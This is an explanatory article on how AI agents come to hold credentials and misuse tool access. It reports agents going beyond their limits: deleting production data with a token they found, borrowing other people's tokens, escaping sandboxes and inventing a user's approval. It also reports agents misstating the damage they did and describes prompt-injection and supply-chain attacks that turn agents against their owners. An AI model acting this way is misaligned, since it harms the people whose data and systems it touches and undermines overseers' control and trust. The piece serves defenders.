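# Security risks of AI agents acquiring credentials or misusing tool access

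## What are credentials and tool permissions, and how does an AI agent come to hold them?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, software carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to repair software, sort email, query databases and operate cloud servers. Most of this work requires a login, so the people who deploy agents give them passwords and keys, or let them run on computers where credentials are already stored. This creates security risks because an agent may pick up a credential that nobody meant it to have, pass one on to an outsider, or use its legitimate access to do something its user never asked for.

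### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The rule in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, is that "the model never runs anything on its own". Other software does the running, in a fixed order:

1. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each.
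2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments (the tool "read file", say, and the name of a file).
3. The software runs the tool. If the tool has to reach something behind a login, this is the step at which a credential comes into play.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
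5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

One user request can take many cycles. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back.

The access therefore belongs to the software at step 3, which runs the model's calls and holds the login to the company's database. The model has no login of its own. A tool call is a proposal, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) insists that it should not be mistaken for a decision that the action is allowed. At step 4, whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text that the model works from. If a command prints a file with a key in it, the key enters the conversation, and later tool calls can use it because the software resends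 the history each time.

### Credentials and what they permit

A credential is a secret, such as a password, that proves identity to a computer system. Programs more often use an API key, a long string that a service issues so that a customer's software can send it requests. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) A token is also a string, and it grants whoever presents it a set of rights, often for a limited time. The fragments of text that a language model processes are also called tokens, but they are unrelated.

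Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it permits. One token might let a program only read files, while another also lets it change them. Surapani and colleagues rate the scope of API keys as coarse, typically a whole account or service endpoint, and their withdrawal as manual and irregular.

Some credentials belong to people and some to programs. A service account is an account for a program, such as the job that copies a company's files every night. A person can also give a program some of their own rights, which is called delegated access and usually uses the OAuth standard. The program sends the user to the service's login page, where the user logs in, sees which rights the program is requesting, and approves them. The service then issues the program a token limited to those rights, which OAuth calls scopes. The program never receives the user's password, and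 the user can revoke the access without changing it.

When a service receives a request, authentication establishes who is asking and authorization determines what they may do. An agent can pass both checks and still do something that nobody wanted. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an OAuth scope such as "email.send" permits sending email but does not specify the recipient or the task for which the user granted the permission. A plain API key gives the service even less information. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over.

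### How access reaches an agent

The simplest way for an agent to get access is through the user's own login. A coding agent that a developer starts on a laptop runs under the developer's account, and by default the operating system gives its commands the developer's permissions. Anthropic warns in the security documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Similarly, an agent that operates the user's web browser has the user's access to sites where the user is already logged in. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists session tokens and one-time passwords from email among the credentials agents have to manage.

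An organisation can instead give the agent a service account, with rights that an administrator sets separately from any employee's. Choosing these rights is difficult. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, whereas an agent selects its tools as it works.

An agent can also obtain keys that nobody deliberately gave it. Developers keep keys in configuration files and in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to any program it starts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys this way, unencrypted. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex describes a default filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, and a setting that turns the filter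 off. The filter can miss a password stored in a variable whose name contains none of those words.

Connectors are the newest way for agents to get credentials and tool permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that agents use to find and call outside tools. Each tool provider runs a program, called an MCP server, that accepts the agent's calls. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. *Authorization* (2026), the MCP specification's section on access, makes authorization optional. Under the specification, remote servers that support authorization should use OAuth, while servers on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment.

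In the remote case, the agent's software first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and lists the scopes it requires, the user approves them in a browser, and the software resends the request with a token valid only for that server. If a later call needs more scopes, the server rejects that call too, and the software requests the new scopes together with all those it requested before. The designers chose this so that the agent would not lose one permission when it gains another, but it also means that the requested access grows over a session and does not shrink.

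The MCP server also needs its own credential to log in to the service it fronts, which may be a password, an API key or an OAuth token. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that the specification does not cover this connection. An agent could therefore present a narrowly scoped token to a server that holds an administrator's key.

An agent can use a credential without holding it. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, the user's credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service, stays on Anthropic's servers, and a go-between program attaches it to the agent's requests. The credential never enters the agent's machine, so the agent can't leak it, but the agent can still do anything the go-between allows.

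*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to lock agents' keys in hardware, describes present practice as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Ambient access is always available to the agent, whether or not the task calls for it, and a bearer secret works for anyone who has a copy. The description is harsh and comes from a paper promoting an alternative. It fits a key in an environment variable rather well, but not the GitHub arrangement.

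### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For agents, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends separate identities for reading and writing, and an OAuth token for each user instead of a shared administrator token.

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the task needs. A user who writes "triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues, states a goal and leaves the model to infer which operations are permitted. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

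Too much access becomes dangerous when someone else can control how an agent uses it. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a company's help assistant has a service account that can read every personnel file, and an employee asks it for a colleague's salary. The database checks the assistant's credential and permissions but not the employee's, so it returns the salary even though the employee has no right to see it. The problem is decades older than language models, and it is the first attack listed in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*.

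Agents add a new way to confuse the deputy, called prompt injection. Someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as instructions. This is possible because in step 4 of the loop, the user's request and the contents of a web page or an email all reach the model as text in one conversation. Bolin explains that in Codex, the software labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these roles don't prevent the model from following injected instructions, and it can give an item the wrong weight.

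Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted text gets an agent to act with the user's authority. They use an inbox to show why this is hard to prevent, since the agent needs permission to read it and any stranger can send instructions to it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) argue in *Agentao* that tools make a model's confusion more dangerous, because a misled agent may change files or move data between systems rather than just produce a bad answer as a chatbot would.

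### An example: the coding agent and the deployment key

In a hypothetical example, a small company runs an online shop and keeps its code in a project folder, along with a configuration file containing a deployment key. This key is a credential that lets whoever presents it publish a new version of the shop to the live servers. When an automated test starts failing because of a date-formatting mistake in the code, a developer starts a coding agent in the folder, asks it to fix the test, and allows it to run commands without asking for approval each time. The agent runs under the developer's login, without a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach).

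| | What the task needs | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The failing test and the code that it checks | Read every file in the folder, including the key, and any other file that the developer's account can read |
| Writing | Change one or two files | Change or delete anything that the developer could |
| Commands | Run the tests | Run any program that the developer could |
| Network | Nothing | Contact any service that the laptop can reach |
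| Live shop | Nothing | Use the key to publish a new version |

Nobody granted the agent the ability in the last row. It follows from the other rows, because the agent can read the key and reach the hosting company over the network, and the company accepts the key from anyone who presents it. Authentication would succeed, and so would authorization, since the key is meant for publishing. Nothing in the request would show that the developer had asked for a repaired test.

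An agent's real access includes everything its tools can reach, everything that the credentials found there permit, and anything further that those permissions bring into reach. If an agent can reach the live servers and they hold the password to the customer database, its access includes that database too. The user's instruction affects what the agent is likely to do but not what it can do, which depends on the files, networks and credentials within its reach.

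Real products are closer to this than one might expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Turning it on would change part of the table. Commands could then write only to the project folder and a few other places, and they would normally need approval to contact the hosting company. The agent could still read the key, because sandboxed commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so users have to name the files themselves.

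The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Codex's sandbox similarly applies to its own shell tool but not to the tools of MCP servers, which are left to enforce their own limits. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's users, says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

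### Testing before release and enforcement at runtime

Developers and their customers have two broad ways to deal with the gap between the table's columns. The first is pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model or agent before anyone releases or uses it. For example, the shop's developers could run the agent on a few hundred repair tasks, in copies of the folder that contain a dummy key, and record how often it opens or tries to use the key.

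Runtime enforcement uses checks outside the model to allow, block or escalate each action while the agent is running. Escalating an action means holding it until a person or some other reviewer decides. In the shop's case, software between the model and its tools could refuse any call that would open the configuration file and ask the developer before allowing any connection to the hosting company.

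## How do agents go beyond the access their task needed?

AI agents have deleted company data and exposed live passwords during routine jobs such as code review, with no attacker involved. These cases involve three different failures, which the online shop can illustrate. If the agent fixes the test and then publishes the fix with the deployment key, it has used a credential that it found but wasn't given. If it deletes the shop's product photos to free up disk space, it has used access that the developer did give it, but for something the task didn't require. If it copies the key into its summary of the fix, it has disclosed a credential, even if nobody ever uses it. Hiding the key would prevent the agent from using or disclosing it, but not from deleting the photos.

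### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had no credential for the deletion, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds with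 a single request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to the company's services. The token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting storage. Crane says that Railway didn't warn of this when the token was created, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

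Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point. The request carried a valid token, so the API carried it out, just as it would have for one of the customer's own scripts. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately, with no undo. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. It also recovered the data, which Tom's Hardware confirmed in its reporting, so the loss Crane described was temporary.

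The two accounts differ about backups and tokens. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, writes that the backups were in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane also writes that every token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment existed, and that this token had the broadest scope because Railway's design made that the easy choice.

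This reply is only a partial answer, because those limits all restrict where a token works. Apart from OAuth, which Railway intends for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no way to let a token change domains without also letting it delete storage. The domains presumably belonged to the live service, so a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production volume.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence about the cause, since a model will produce an explanation on request whether or not it matches what led to the action. The rule that the model quoted from its instructions forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, but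 does not mention hosting companies or storage. A careful engineer would be just as cautious about deleting storage, but nothing outside the model forced it to be. Crane concludes that such instructions are advice and that enforcement has to be built into the API and the token system.

### Replit, nine months earlier

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted data from a production database. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. It already had access to the database, unlike the PocketOS agent, which had to find a key before it could reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

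In this case, the agent used access it already had for something its task didn't require. It was working in development, the equivalent of PocketOS's staging environment, and nothing separated development from the live database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases, improving its rollback system, which restores an earlier state, and building a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Masad also acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

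A planning mode helps only if something enforces it. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Cursor's planning mode, after an agent deleted files and terminated running programs even though the user had told it not to run anything.

Lemkin also recovered his data. The agent had said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. An agent's account of the damage it has just done is evidently unreliable, and a user who believed this agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

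### Credentials in the output

Deleted data gets noticed quickly. A disclosed password may not, because everything keeps working until someone misuses it.

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) of Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, tested agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with different models. In one test, they told an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The form asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual content restrictions, and its instructions mentioned that it had access to a tool for managing credentials. Although nobody had asked for any credentials, the agent put the entire contents of its credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and tokens for GitHub.

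This is weak evidence about the large commercial models that most companies use. Kirk and Daly found that agents running on Claude models were often more careful. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its conversation and refused to write code that would expose them. In another test, an agent whose model they don't name gave a user a long-lived token for a test Gmail account when the user asked for it in Telegram, a messaging app. The agent then correctly warned that this was a security risk and that the user should revoke the token, but the token was already in the chat.

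Another OpenClaw agent was asked to set up a scheduled job on the social network X. It requested the user's login details in the same kind of chat, which is not end-to-end encrypted. In a further test, the agent was supposed to search X but opened a new browser that wasn't logged in. It accepted a suggestion to use the login session from the computer's other browser, and only technical problems stopped it.

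Several of Okta's remaining tests assume an attacker who has taken over the user's chat account, which is a different problem. Okta recommends central control over which credentials agents can reach and for how long. It sells roughly that kind of control, but the pie-shop result would be just as concerning if a university had published it.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a November article on the technology site TechRadar, describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer instead, presumably meaning environment variables, and live passwords ended up in its output. The exposed credentials included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system, and the assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions. TechRadar tags the article with the name of NordLayer,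 a security vendor, so this story too may be linked to a commercial interest. The failure is still an ordinary one, because reading everything is often the shortest way for an agent to find a missing setting, even though a code review gives it no reason to print all the others.

Sometimes the software around the model leaks credentials. Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, and its "don't ask again" option saves the approved command in a settings file. Any password in the command is saved too, and developers who upload their project folder to a public site can expose it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories that had leaked in connection with this feature. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature*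 (2026) adds that 1,160 of the secrets were outside the main settings file, in old versions of the projects, a second settings file that teams share, and saved transcripts of conversations with the agent. Deleting a password from the current version of a file therefore doesn't remove it from these other places.

No model had to misbehave for this to happen. The user approved a command and the tool stored it as designed.

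It is harder to establish how much agents add to the leaks that people already cause. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 29 million secrets newly exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. TFiR's *AI Code Is Leaking 29M Secrets* reports that, in GitGuardian's data, 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code's help contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of those made by people alone. Because this comparison is not an experiment, the difference may have other causes. People who use coding agents may be less experienced, or may be building applications that need more keys.

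### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them and publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These reports are the best public record of small overreaches that cause no outage and that outsiders would not otherwise hear about.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later deleted the PocketOS database, describes two cases in which the model used credentials it had found. In the first, a user asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and used a misplaced token it found there. Anthropic says the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else. In the second, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for that. It found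 a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to post a question to a help bot in a public channel under its user's name. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but not for this purpose.

The card also lists cases where the model misused access it did have. When one program it had started seemed broken, it shut down every program the user was running on the system. In another project, it destroyed changes a user had made.

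Anthropic calls such incidents occasional and gives no rate. It used an older Claude model to check about 10% of the new model's actions in coding work and found more cases of the new model acquiring tokens aggressively or switching to overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed.

According to the same card, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions, such as deleting data volumes, in a set of more than a hundred simulated coding tasks. This doesn't contradict what happened in April, since a model can improve on average and still delete somebody's volume, but a customer who read the card would not have expected the deletion.

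Anthropic reports a number of instances in which earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a later, more capable model, searched for credentials, tried to escape sandboxes or tried to raise their own permissions. In several of these, the model reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier internal versions. Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved, but adds that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent".

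Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which covers most of the company's internal traffic, states that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single replies from the model). It gives the same upper limit for cases in which the model assumed it had more permission than its instructions gave. In one of these, the model treated a user's request to publish a document as authorization to overwrite a different file, after a safeguard had already blocked the attempt. In another, an agent took a supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although the human in charge had told both agents to leave it alone. Once, the model invented a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change.

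The figures for other recent models are similar. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers (separate models that can block an action), and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately, all in fewer than 0.01% of cases. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what the user had authorized, and very rarely started further agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviors also occurred in at most 0.01% of completions.

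Even a low rate per completion can add up over a long task, because an agent produces a completion on every pass through its loop. If the true rate were at the ceiling of one in 10,000 and incidents were spread evenly, about 3% of tasks with 300 completions would include one. The share could be lower, because the true rate may be well below the ceiling and incidents probably cluster in tasks that go wrong. It could also be higher, because the monitoring counts only the incidents it detects and covers Anthropic's own staff, who presumably supervise agents better than most people do.

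### An eager model or a broad credential?

Crane blames both the agent and the hosting company, while most commentary leans towards one or the other. One explanation is that the model puts too much weight on finishing the task, so when it is blocked, it looks for a workaround instead of stopping to ask. The other is that the credential is too broad, and any program holding it, however cautious, will eventually do damage.

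If agents overreach because they are eager to finish a task, overreach should follow obstacles and should vary between models that have the same access. Three incidents fit the first prediction. The PocketOS deletion followed a credential mismatch, the borrowing of the GitHub token followed a missing login, and the password leak followed a missing file. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview also describes a willingness to take misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks".

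Anthropic also tested this directly by giving Opus 4.6 office tasks on a computer altered to make the tasks impossible. Some setups included an obvious, tempting workaround, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 used these slightly less often than its predecessor, but it was more prone to other workarounds. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. Instructions not to use such workarounds didn't stop it in these tasks, although better instructions did help in coding work.

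The best evidence on how models differ comes from the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate authorization, cut each one off just before that point, and had several models continue from there in a simulated environment. Because all the models started from the same position, differences in access can't explain the differences in results. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were both more prone to destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's actions tended to have a larger impact, such as changing a shared database and not just local code. The test was designed to provoke destructive actions, and Anthropic flags only 1–2% of sessions as destructive. Still, the results show that the risk depends on the model and that a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

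If the credential is the problem, the size of the damage should depend on what the credential permits, and changing the credential or the service behind it should help even if the model stays the same. Railway's repair fits this well, because if the same agent made the same bad guess with the same token today, PocketOS would have two days to undo it. The conditions for a repeat seem to be common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% of organizations reported that their agents often end up with more access than necessary. Kaplan cites this figure in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, written on behalf of Aembit, which commissioned the survey and sells access management, so the figure deserves some caution. The survey also relied on what organizations believe about their agents rather than on an audit.

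The two explanations are compatible for most of these incidents. An agent's eagerness mainly affects how often it tries something it shouldn't, and the credential determines what happens when it does. The PocketOS deletion required both, since it would not have happened if the model had stopped to ask before using the token, or if the token could only change domains.

A few cases do separate eagerness from overly broad access as explanations. Eagerness doesn't explain the pie-shop form leak, because nothing blocked the agent and an email address would have completed the task. The leak looks like incompetence in a weak model, and it was possible only because the model could read the whole credential store. Overly broad access doesn't explain the borrowed GitHub token. The user had asked for a code change to be submitted, so a token that permitted only that would have served the model just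 as well. The problem was that the token belonged to someone else, which narrower scopes don't fix. Someone would have had to keep the token out of the model's reach, or check when it was used that it belonged to the person who had asked for the work.

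## How do outsiders reach credentials through agents?

Outsiders have used AI agents to reach passwords and tokens in four ways. They can mislead an agent through something it reads, get a malicious package or plugin onto the computer where it runs, steal the tokens that a company has issued to it, or run their own agents to collect credentials. PocketOS and Replit lost data with no attacker involved, and a more careful model might have prevented both incidents. A careful model helps less against outsiders, and it doesn't help at all if they steal the tokens, because they never have to interact with the model.

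### Misleading an agent through what it reads

*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park's analysis for the security company Trend Micro, describes a company that connects an agent to its production database to sort support tickets. Anyone can file a ticket, and one ticket contains instructions meant for the agent. The agent follows them, collecting every authentication token in the database and posting the tokens in a comment thread that customers can read. It does this from its own service account, with tools the company approved, and no alarm goes off.

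Park calls this pattern "return-to-tool". It is a form of prompt injection in which the planted text gets the agent to use its authorized tools against the person or company it works for. The name comes from return-oriented programming, an older attack in which the attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code instead of bringing new code. In return-to-tool, the agent's tools take the place of those fragments.

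Park doesn't use the term, but this is a confused-deputy failure, like the help assistant that gave away a colleague's salary. The service account has permission to read the tokens and post comments, so the database and the ticketing system correctly accept its requests. If an engineer asked the same agent to list the tokens for an audit, the database would receive an identical request. The two requests differ only in their purpose, which neither request includes.

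This is also why the usual defences do little to stop these attacks. Filters at the edge of a network scan for hostile code, but a support ticket is ordinary prose. A sandbox keeps the agent away from other systems, but the attack uses only systems the agent can already access. The log doesn't reveal the attack either, because the agent's actions appear as routine operations.

Park is less convincing about permissions. Park argues that least privilege can't help because a database role controls which tables an agent can read but not which rows. PostgreSQL, the database in these examples, can restrict rows too if an administrator sets that up. An agent that sorts tickets also doesn't need a table of authentication tokens, and removing its role's access to that table would have stopped this leak, whatever the ticket said.

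It would not stop every such attack, because the agent needs some of the data. In another of Park's scenarios, a ticket gets the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has, which amounts to ransomware without any malicious program. A support agent may well need to read and correct email addresses, but it rarely needs to change all of them at once. Limiting the number of rows it can change would therefore be more useful here than restricting it to fewer tables.

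These are researchers' demonstrations. Park says the token leak is not hypothetical, but names no victim and supports the claim with the popularity of a flawed component. The component, an MCP server for PostgreSQL, was advertised as read-only but had a known flaw that let callers bypass that restriction. It had more than 100,000 downloads from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software, though downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Trend Micro reported the problem to Docker in January 2026, and the component disappeared from the library soon afterwards. The flaw had been public for more than a year. Park says it mattered so little before because no person would stumble on the right sequence of requests, whereas an agent will send whatever a ticket describes.

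To see whether better models would refuse, Trend Micro tested a doctored passport image that told an agent that extracts data from identity documents to reveal other customers' records. It tried the image on 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and reports full or partial success against nearly every vendor. Park argues that a high refusal rate is not enough when the attacker can try again. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse a similar one, but the attacker can vary the wording. Someone might also notice 20 strange tickets.

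The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that a researcher, Guan, found that injected text could make the companies' widely used coding agents leak credentials. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the finding a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500 for it. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation. None of them issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the shared catalogue of software flaws that security scanners rely on), so people running older versions may never learn they are exposed.

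The Next Web's story describes flaws, not thefts, but it suggests that the public record understates this kind of attack, because the companies best placed to report it have not treated it as worth announcing. An agent can leak only what it can read. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the GitHub credential never enters the agent's machine, and the same arrangement would have left these agents with less to leak.

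### Supplying a malicious package

Outsiders can reach agents through poisoned software as well as text. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, warns that a single poisoned extension, model component or data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for exploring a company's network. In the best-documented case, attackers poisoned an ordinary developer tool, which then used agents already on the victims' computers.

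On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software, on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the maintainers' account of the attack. The malicious versions were available for four hours. When a developer installed one, it ran a script that searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository with "s1ngularity" in its name. The attack is named after these repositories.

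Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the attack to mid-September and says it began with phishing emails to package maintainers. The maintainers' account contradicts both details, and Okta may have confused the attack with a separate one on npm that September. The security firm Safety, whose researcher Paul McCarty is the main source for Okta's article, also dates the attack to late August and traces it to an insecure automated workflow.

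According to Okta's article, the script checked whether the computer had a command-line agent such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, and if so told the agent to search the disk and list the files most likely to contain secrets. The attackers wanted GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys, and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. They used at least four versions of their instructions, apparently because the agents sometimes refused, missed files or took too long. When McCarty tested the instructions, agents sometimes "just went into YOLO mode" and ignored their own safeguards.

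Okta calls this one of the first attacks to use agents on the victim's machine to steal credentials. That seems right, but the agents contributed less than this description suggests. The script ran under the developer's own account, so it could already read every file the agent could. It needed help only in deciding where to look, and developers' keys tend to be in a fairly small number of well-known places. Unlike the agent in the support-ticket attack, which has access that the attacker lacks, this one was more like a search tool already on the machine. Stricter limits on the agent would have left the same files open to the script.

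The victims were the developers who installed the package, and their employers. The Hacker News (2025) reported 2,349 leaked credentials. According to the maintainers it quotes, the script also changed victims' settings so that opening a terminal asked for the system password and then shut down the machine, which appears to have been vandalism. In *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, McCarty describes a second phase in which someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

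The script published the secrets it stole, so anyone could collect them. According to a timeline from the security company StepSecurity, npm removed the malicious versions at 02:44 UTC, but GitHub did not hide the repositories containing the secrets until 09:05, more than six hours later. Nx has about six million installs a week, or roughly 140,000 in an average four-hour period, so many more credentials could have leaked, although many of those installs would have fetched older, clean versions.

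The attack began with another stolen credential, the npm token used to publish Nx packages. An automated check on proposed code changes treated text from an outsider as a command and ran it with the repository's own permissions. This closely resembles prompt injection, although no language model was involved. Strumpflohner explains that the check had write access because the repository still used GitHub's old default, which let every automated job write as well as read. GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones. With write access, the attackers could start the publishing process and steal the npm token from it.

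The malicious Nx packages lacked the signature that showed where the genuine ones came from. The maintainers used this difference to work out what had happened, but it protected nobody at the time because npm installs unsigned packages anyway. If developers had turned on a check that blocked unsigned packages, it would have stopped the attack at the first download.

Nx has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The registry now authenticates the project's publishing system directly, and a person has to approve each release with a second login factor. These measures would have limited the original theft. Strumpflohner recommends that developers who installed the package use a credential manager instead of keeping plain-text keys in configuration files. A credential manager would also protect the online shop's deployment key, from a careless agent as much as from a malicious package.

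### Stealing the tokens issued to an agent

An attacker who has an agent's token can use it without going through the agent. The largest known case involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers. Each company gave Drift an OAuth token so that it could record those conversations in the company's Salesforce account, where many companies keep customer records and support cases.

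Between August 8 and August 18, 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers counted more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler confirmed that they were affected. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens from there. The break-in at one supplier exposed hundreds of companies' accounts, although none of those companies had mishandled its own passwords.

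The attackers seem to have wanted more than the customer records. Google found that they searched the exported data for further credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. Support cases can contain these because customers paste them in when reporting a problem. Cloudflare searched its own exposed cases and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Google also found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

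Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, after the attackers had exported the data. Restricting the internet addresses that could use the tokens would have stopped the attackers earlier, as it did at Okta. Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The token was valid and had the right scope, but the attempt failed because the attackers weren't connecting from an address Okta had approved.

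Narrower scopes would also have helped, though less. A chat agent has to look up and create contacts, but it is hard to see why it would need to export years of support cases. The model behind Drift was irrelevant to the attack because the attackers never sent it a message. A company could therefore have tested the chat agent for months before putting it on the website without learning anything about this risk.

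### Running agents to collect credentials

Attackers can also have agents steal credentials for them. On September 8, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign in which a group, probably seeking money, collected thousands of credentials this way. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the group first broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure, then used an AI coding chatbot and prewritten instructions to set up a team of agents there. The agents scanned for credentials, collected them, and handled errors without an operator.

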